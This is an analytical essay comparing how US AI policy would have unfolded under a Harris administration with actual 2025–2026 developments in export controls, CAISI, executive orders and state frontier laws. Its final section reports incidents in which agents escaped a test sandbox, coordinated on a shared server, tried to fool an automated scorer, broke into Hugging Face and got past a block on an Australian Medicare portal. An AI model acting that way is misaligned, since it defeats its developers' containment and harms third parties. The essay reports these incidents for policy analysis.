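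Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August 2024 to oppose the bill. House Science Committee Democrats list them as Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. Only the first three represented Silicon Valley, so local jobs can't fully explain the opposition. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, separately spoke out against the bill, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, wanted more work on it, according to KQED.

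The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that the eight thought the science of regulating AI was too young, and that the bill focused on extreme dangers rather than deepfakes and disinformation. In London, Harris had given everyday harms more attention than catastrophic ones, so a lobbyist could have made the same case to her without sounding hostile to regulation. Lofgren also argued that AI regulation belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the days of floppy disks. Congress's failure to pass even the institute bill that winter supported his point.

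Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, even outside high-risk settings. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and that California had a role, and said a state law might be necessary if Congress did not act. But he wanted one based on evidence, and he cited the AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the right approach.

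Newsom's first reason for vetoing the bill was equally an argument for extending it to more models. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an interest in keeping them happy. Readers can't tell from his message how much the lobbying influenced him. Democratic majorities in both houses of the legislature had passed the bill despite much of the same pressure, so the industry could not count on Democrats to block bills it opposed.

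The SB 1047 case suggests that under Harris, prominent Democrats would have opposed liability and shutdown requirements for developers, but not necessarily reporting requirements. Lofgren would probably have chaired the House Science Committee if Democrats had won the House. She opposed SB 1047 and supported more money for the institute in 2026, so her position was fairly close to that of most companies. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that, after the veto, ARI had asked Pelosi and others to pass federal versions of the parts they had praised, such as whistleblower protection. It would have been natural for Harris to ask them for a modest whistleblower bill.

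### Access to a Harris White House

Some of the most vocal opponents of regulation would have had less access under Harris. The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* names Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among Trump's supporters. Andreessen wanted government to leave AI largely alone. Musk's position is harder to classify, because he signed a call to pause the training of powerful models in the same month of 2023 that he founded xAI. After a Harris victory, Andreessen would have lobbied Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, who already agreed with much of his position.

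Harris had her own allies in the technology industry. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and co-founder of LinkedIn, was a prominent donor, and Harris's brother-in-law Tony West took leave as Uber's chief legal officer to advise the campaign. In July 2024 Hoffman said publicly that he hoped she would replace Lina Khan, the competition regulator whom many technology investors disliked. This shows that donors felt free to ask her for milder policy, though his request concerned mergers and competition rather than frontier models.

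Access would have mattered most for details that few voters notice, such as the number of days a company has to answer BIS. A president is unlikely to overrule her commerce secretary on that, but a call from her staff may be enough to change it. The developers would also have had bigger requests, including data center permits and easier chip exports. They might have accepted quarterly reports with little objection if they thought the administration was helping them build.

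### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry began spending heavily on elections after Trump took office. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, enough to fund the AI Safety Institute for ten years at its 2024 budget. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that backs AI safeguards.

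A similar committee would probably have appeared under Harris, with perhaps an 80 percent chance of raising at least $50 million by the midterms. State bills gave investors a reason to organize regardless of who was president, and the cryptocurrency industry had shown in 2024 how to do it. With a Democrat in the White House, more of the money might have gone to Republicans.

The larger effect would have been on members of Congress considering compulsory testing or liability, who would have known that supporting either could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The reporting rule was a less likely target because the developers had not asked BIS to drop it. But a general campaign against federal AI regulation could still have persuaded Republicans to block the rule in a spending bill, which is one reason to treat its 80 percent chance of surviving Congress with caution.

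### What the industry would have accepted

The table gives the author's estimates of the chance that most leading developers or cloud providers would have openly tried to stop each measure instead of asking for changes.

| Measure under Harris | Likely response | Chance of open opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by the institute | Support, with limits on publishing results | 5% |
| BIS reporting rule | Accept, with fewer reports and narrower questions | 15% |
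| Customer checks by cloud companies | Large providers narrow them, small ones oppose them | 35% |
| Cloud reports on foreign AI training | Delay them or shift the duty to customers | 50% |
| Compulsory testing before release | Oppose, except perhaps Anthropic | 75% |
| Liability and shutdown duties | Oppose | 85% |

The last two would have needed a statute, so the industry would have fought hardest against measures that Congress was already very unlikely to pass. The companies would have had their main practical influence on the two Commerce rules, where each concession looked reasonable alone, but several together could have left officials with late and incomplete information.

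### The change in company positions in 2026

In October 2025 trade groups still saw little need for new federal requirements. NetChoice (2025) applauded the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for promising to dismantle regulatory burdens. By 2026 CCIA was arguing for a single AI rulebook, and developers had moved closer to supporting some binding federal rules.

The accidents of 2026 are only part of the explanation. Anthropic endorsed a narrower California safety bill in September 2025, about ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Many companies also wanted a federal law to override a growing number of state laws, and were willing to accept some duties in return. They would have had the same interest under Harris, but they might already have been filing reports with BIS and could have argued that they were regulated enough.

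The change suggests that an AI company could accept reporting and outside checks and still be profitable, which weakens the 2024 objections about cost. But it can't show that the companies would have accepted compulsory testing in early 2025. No developer then had to explain why its own agents had broken into another company, and a firm that volunteered for stricter rules would have risked losing ground to rivals that did not. The comments from October 2024 are better evidence for that period, because the developers wrote them before the accidents and without knowing who would win the election.

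## What federal and state governments did instead in 2025 and 2026

The effect of the 2024 election is the difference between the continued Biden-era course and the actual one, most of which is on the public record. Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rule and Commerce published no final version, so BIS never had to choose between quarterly and annual reports. Trump's officials dropped some inherited policies but kept the testing institute. In 2026 they also introduced new controls, some of which closely resembled Biden's.

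### Eighteen months without a chip rule

In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, two days before companies had to comply. The department promised a replacement.

In the meantime, exporters had guidance that BIS issued on the day it dropped the rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), an exporter might need a license if it knew that a customer would use its chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if that customer only rented computing time. BIS also listed signs of smuggling, such as a sudden jump in orders or delivery to a home address. The guidance did little to restrict ordinary Chinese AI companies with no known military purpose.

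A company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent them. Since October 2023, BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that BIS had not expressly said whether this rule covered a data center in a country such as Malaysia that rented its chips to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips.

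In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft replacement rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official called the draft preliminary. The draft sounds similar to the worldwide licensing the department had dropped ten months earlier.

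On 16 November 2026 BIS finally released an interim final rule, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.
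- Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.
- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States.
- Most of the diffusion rule formally disappears, including its control on sending model weights abroad.

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Each of those performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If one Chinese company rented the whole allowance at a data center and ran it at full speed, a model at the threshold of Biden's reporting rule would take:

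10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or a little over four years.

The limit is therefore low enough to hinder frontier training. BIS also combines data centers that share work over a network when applying the limit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large cluster between two buildings.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Agencies seldom credit others with writing their rules. BIS also maintains that the rentals had been illegal since 2023. If so, officials left the ban unenforced while an industry grew by violating it. Otherwise, the business was legal until November 2026.

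Under Harris, the diffusion rule would have applied eighteen months and four days before the interim rule did. The diffusion rule's restrictions on AI models would also have limited some of the rentals, according to the National Law Review. Allies and chip companies had objected strongly to the diffusion rule, so her officials would probably have softened its country allocations. The author estimates a 75 percent chance that most of it would still have been in force in October 2026.

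### H200 sales to Chinese companies

While Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, Commerce was approving direct sales to them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records, released by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026, which show that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May of that year. The total included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Tencent's allowance is about 200 times the number of chips that BIS now treats as significant when Chinese companies rent them.

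None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore good evidence of American policy but no evidence that Chinese developers gained computing power from it.

The approval of H200 sales to China is the sharpest contrast with Biden's export policy. Under Biden, BIS reviewed license applications to send chips of this class to China with a presumption of denial. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, an argument Biden's officials knew and rejected. There is about a 5 percent chance that a Harris administration would have approved H200 sales on anything like this scale.

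Enforcement is harder to compare. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and on 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted buyers. BIS was short of money for enforcement under Biden too, so a Harris administration might also have been slow to act.

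### The institute under Trump

The AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025, is the best evidence of continuity because it kept testing models with their developers' consent. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington.

Its position deteriorated in 2026:

- April: the White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job.
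- May: Commerce deletes the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- June: the administration stops CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
- By November: Burns's successor, Chris Fall, has resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is acting director.

Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. A Harris White House would not have shared that dislike. It might have worried about appointing someone from a company that the institute tests, but presumably before he started.

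Money was a smaller difference, since CAISI's funding in 2026 was at the bottom of the range estimated for the continued course.

In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, since the institute's distance from the president was also one of its main weaknesses under Biden. But the center can neither publish its results nor keep a director, so it is poorly placed to resist pressure from the people it reports to.

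CAISI still publishes guidance. In October 2026, it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to accidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended work on AI incidents.

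By then the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for most companies in the short term.

### The order of 2 June 2026

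Trump returned to testing new models in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the models with other trusted partners, and may help it choose those partners. Early access is meant to let the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, strengthen their defenses.

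The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government may have it for more than 30 days before the public does. Everything is voluntary, and under one clause the testing section can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Trump nearly signed a stricter version of the order first. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The signed order also included the commerce secretary, but only as one of several officials whom the lead agencies had to consult.

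The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) calls it the first of Trump's AI orders to give the federal government a role in assessing what advanced systems can do. CAISI had been doing such tests all along, so both descriptions are right only about presidential orders. The order gave the main role to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. Three days later, Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum, which had given that role to the institute.

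The June order is narrower than Biden's memorandum because it covers models based only on their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test that model, but outside the framework.

Biden's memorandum gave the NSA until 21 February 2025 to be able to run rapid classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Trump's order also came later, giving agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop their own tests. That deadline was a little over seventeen months after the NSA's. The real delay may have been shorter, because the NSA could have built its tests under the memorandum without announcing them.

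Officials finished the framework for voluntary access by early August but did not disclose its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. A nonprofit sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

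Keeping a hacking test secret makes sense because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a list of participating companies. Under Harris, the institute would probably have kept publishing the unclassified parts of its tests.

### Two companies' models held back

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and temporarily blocked them. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Both measures were stronger than anything the Biden administration did to an American model, and neither was based on an AI safety law.

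CAISI's tests had little influence in the Anthropic case, which Transformer describes as a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently mattered less. After the block, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access.

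The two cases weaken the objection that the continued course would have lacked the power to hold back a model. The reporting rule gave BIS no such power, but export control law evidently gave Commerce some, and Harris's officials would have had the same law. They also would not have needed a compulsory licensing system to delay a release. OpenAI waited even though the June order disclaimed any authority for such a system. A company that depends on the federal government for so much else has reasons to wait when the White House asks.

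The earlier estimate of a one-in-three chance that the institute's findings would publicly delay or change a release under Harris still seems about right. The delays under Trump came from the White House rather than from published test results, so they are stronger evidence that officials can delay a model than that testers can persuade officials to do so.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them from hacking, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor and a board committee provide further checks.

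The Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date.

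The Accord closely resembles the commitments that Biden and Harris obtained in July 2023. Four of the seven companies that signed those also signed the Accord; the most important absences are Amazon and Microsoft. The outside auditor goes beyond the 2023 promises. Harris would very probably have asked for new commitments after the accidents of 2026 (perhaps a 90 percent chance), and she could have built on a text that most of the companies had already accepted.

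On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It must report by 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that Americans want to know that the government is requiring frontier labs to address harms. The task force is considering requiring companies to report incidents. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. A reporting requirement would go further than the draft by Biden's officials, which did not require companies to report accidents promptly.

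### State laws on frontier models

While the federal government relied on voluntary cooperation, California and New York passed laws with binding duties. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes those laws as part of a tension between Washington and the states. Illinois lawmakers also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

**California.** Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of the risks they assessed. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of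 death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

One duty in California's law is similar to the BIS reporting rule. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The threshold is the same as in the BIS draft, except that California explicitly counts the computing power used in later stages of training, which closes the loophole in the draft's definition of a "training run". California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, 100 times the current maximum under the Defense Production Act for refusing to provide information.

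BIS would still have learned things that California does not, such as who owns large computing clusters, what training a company has planned for the next six months and who holds its model weights. It could also have asked follow-up questions and passed the answers to specialists with security clearances, while a state emergency office has few people who can judge the quality of a hacking test.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could affect events in 2026 only by leading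 companies to prepare early.

These laws considerably narrow the gap between actual policy and a continued Biden-era course. In October 2026 the largest developers were legally required to report serious incidents and document their risks, which no US jurisdiction had required when Biden left office. The federal government had no part in creating these requirements and spent much of the period trying to remove others like them.

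### Federal attempts to override the states

The administration tried twice in 2025 to get Congress to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced the vote.

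In December 2025 Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed a parallel effort at the Federal Communications Commission. By June 2026 the push had stalled in the courts.

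The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of everyday harm that Harris emphasized. There is no sign that the department has persuaded a court to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, so without Congress Trump could do little more than withhold money and sue. But the threat of losing broadband money may have influenced later state laws, because governors had to weigh it when considering strict bills. The full effect cannot be measured, since it would include bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

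### Whether states would have done as much under Harris

California's legislature passed SB 1047 while Biden's order was in force and Harris was running for president, so an active federal government did not deter it. Newsom had left room for a state law if Congress did not act, and Congress very probably would not have acted under Harris. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, would have had the same reasons to try again with a narrower bill.

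But if BIS had been about to publish its rule in the summer of 2025, developers could have told Newsom that they would soon be reporting the same information to the federal government. A Democratic governor might have preferred to wait for a Democratic president's rule. Lobbyists would have found some support for waiting among Democrats in Congress, such as Zoe Lofgren.

There is about an 80 percent chance that California would have passed something like SB 53 by October 2026, and about a 65 percent chance that New York would have passed something like the RAISE Act. The laws might have had fewer reporting duties, since those overlap most with the BIS draft, and more whistleblower protection, which the draft lacked. Harris would almost certainly not have cut broadband money to punish such states. The industry would still have lobbied for a single federal law, but it would have had to offer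 her something in return.

### Convergence or lost time

By August 2026, the two courses had arguably converged. The government had a classified hacking test and early access to new models, it had held back models from two leading developers, and CAISI had continued under another name. In the following months, Trump's officials added the Accord and restricted Chinese use of overseas chips, and Clayton talked about compulsory incident reports. Most of these measures would have been familiar to Harris's officials.

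But that argument compares Trump's policy in 2026 with Biden's in 2024. Biden's policy would also have changed in those two years if it had continued, and the models that alarmed Trump's officials would have alarmed Harris's. On classified testing, the Trump administration reached roughly the point in mid-2026 that Biden's memorandum had scheduled for early 2025, and only for hacking.

The opposite claim, that the country lost eighteen months, is most accurate for chip controls, because only guidance replaced the diffusion rule in the meantime. It is exaggerated for testing, which CAISI never stopped. Neither claim is right for reports to the federal government, because actual policy still included no equivalent of the reporting rule, and California's law only partly overlaps with that rule.

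The institute's loss of standing is probably the more lasting harm. Commerce could issue a new chip rule in a day once someone had written it. The institute has lost two directors in a year and the public can no longer see its test results, so it will need longer to persuade good scientists to join and agencies to listen. The Trump administration's defenders can argue that moving the work to the NSA made it stronger, because the NSA has far more money and authority than the institute ever had. That may be true for hacking, but the NSA is a poor substitute for biology and for anything the public ought to know before using a model.

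In the table, the entries for the continued course and the staffing differences are the author's estimates.

| Instrument | Continued course by October 2026 | Actual course | Difference in timing, strength and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | 51% chance of a federal rule in force | No federal rule; California's law since January 2026 | Similar timing; tougher fines but less information; no BIS team reading reports |
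| Checks on foreign cloud customers | 45% chance of a rule in force | No final cloud rule; limits on Chinese use of overseas data centers from November 2026 | Later; stronger against China, nothing on other foreign training; about five fewer full-time staff |
| Worldwide chip licensing | Diffusion rule from May 2025, probably softened | Dropped; licenses for five more countries from November 2026 | Eighteen months later and much narrower; fewer licensing staff needed |
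| H200 sales to China | Refused | Nearly 880,000 chips approved, none shipped by May 2026 | Opposite policy since December 2025; little difference in staff |
| Testing institute | $15 million to $30 million, results published | About $15 million, no permanent director, no results published since June 2026 | Testing uninterrupted; weaker standing; perhaps 20 fewer staff |
| Classified testing | Hacking and nuclear tests from 2025, then chemical and biological pilots | Hacking framework finished in August 2026 | Up to seventeen months later for hacking; biology outside the framework; NSA staff in both cases |
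| Holding back a model | Persuasion, with export controls in reserve | Anthropic's models blocked and GPT-5.6 delayed in mid-2026 | Stronger in practice but less predictable; no dedicated staff |
| Company commitments | New promises likely after the accidents of 2026 | Accord of September 2026 | Similar timing; similar strength; company staff do the work |
| State frontier laws | California 80% likely, New York 65% | Both enacted in 2025 | Slightly more state law under Trump; state staff in both cases |

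## What the continued course would have changed in the events of 2026

An earlier or stronger policy matters only if it changes what happens. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website and broke into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework.

If the BIS reporting rule had been in force, the same filing would have covered all three. OpenAI's notice would have been due on 15 July. If BIS had taken two weeks to send its questions, as in the earlier example, the answers would have been due on 28 August.

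| Event | Date | Relative to 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 71 days before |
| Agents start breaking into Hugging Face | 11 July | 48 days before |
| A model related to Astra takes control of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 40 days before |
| OpenAI starts releasing Astra | 3 September | 6 days after |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The company had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software and a known flaw and has to break in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Many agents given those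 tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report of August 2026:

- 12 May: an agent leaves a note for other agents on a server that supplies software packages. Others soon use the server as a message board.
- 26 May: agents exploit a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access.
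- 27 June: a security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advises that nobody needs to stop it.
- 5 July: after an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the server. They rebuild it, and hacking tests resume on 7 July.
- 8 July: agents reach the internet again.
- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion.
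- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. It informs the public the next day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the record of missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, though it is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized that record as a failure to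 notice or act on several signs.

The reporting rule is the part of the continued course that best fits this case. It covered training whether or not the developer planned a release, and the research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train either model, but both were probably above the reporting threshold. The institute's voluntary tests fit less well. NIST describes the 2026 agreements with developers as covering evaluations before a model becomes public and assessments afterwards, so a model that stays inside the company may never reach either stage.

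GPT-5.6 did reach that stage and still took part in the attack. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June, and TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would comply. That same day, agents inside OpenAI took administrator control of the package server. Officials were deciding which customers could use the model while the more urgent danger was in OpenAI's own test environment, and the company did not discover the takeover for another nine days. AlgeriaTech, a minor outlet, reports that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wider release. If so, the government had tested one of the two models and still had no warning, because testing what a model can do does not show whether its developer can contain it.

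The reporting rule would have given BIS one earlier chance to hear about the problem. Answers to the questions that followed the April notice would have been due on 29 May, three days after an OpenAI research team noticed the forbidden internet access. But the team's observation would have been very unlikely to reach a federal filing in three days, since the company's security leaders had still not grasped its importance in July. The next answers, due on 28 August, would have arrived two days after OpenAI published its technical report.

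In reality, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on the incident by 23 July, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. It is unclear whether any official knew before the public did. The White House, CISA and the Commerce Department did not answer reporters who asked whether OpenAI had informed them, according to Vesti.bg's *Моделите на OpenAI „се освободиха“ и извършиха кибератака*.

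Neither draft would have given a Harris official who knew about the 27 June alert the power to stop the tests, but she would have had plenty of influence. If her administration had also been reviewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have wanted its approval, and a call from the commerce secretary could well have halted the tests for a few days. But she would have had difficulty finding out about the alert in time. With the drafts as written, the break-in would almost certainly have happened on the same dates.

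### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, blocked a request from an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending. The agent got around the block and accessed files that were not public. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that this happened during a training exercise. The portal holds aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Accounts differ on whether the agent's activity affected three other government websites.

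*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia received no notice until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting, adds that OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency in charge did not alert Australia's cybersecurity service until 15 September.

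The notice took 84 days to reach Australia. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, so for roughly 58 of those days it did not know about the access. It then took about 26 days to tell anyone in Canberra. A duty to report incidents could have shortened only those 26 days, unless it had also made companies search their records more often.

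The cloud rule would not have applied to an American company's agent on a foreign computer. The reporting rule might have helped slightly. OpenAI knew about the access by 28 August, 13 days before the email to Australia, and would have had to disclose it if BIS had asked about accidents.

BIS might then have had trouble passing the warning on, because an intrusion into a statistics portal would have been a weak reason for the president to lift the Defense Production Act's confidentiality. It would have been easier to press OpenAI to tell the Australians itself. If the Biden-era course had continued, there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that Australia would have heard at least a week earlier, and the intrusion would almost certainly still have happened.

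The United States had victims too. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI had warned dozens of organizations by 25 September, and newspapers reported that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was among those affected.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the case where testing before release worked roughly as Biden's officials had intended. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. OpenAI's system card describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, whether a user asks for it or the model does it unprompted. The company also isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it.

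Altman said that Astra had by then been through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had requested no changes to its safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a göre, yeni model "GPT-6 Astra" üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını bulabiliyor*. UK AISI also tested a version before release, in simulations that touched no real systems, with OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated software projects. It attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being told to, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

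The comparison with GPT-5.6 matters more than the rate itself because the testers had removed a protection that ordinary users cannot turn off. A later British test points the same way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on UK AISI's hardest simulated corporate network before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

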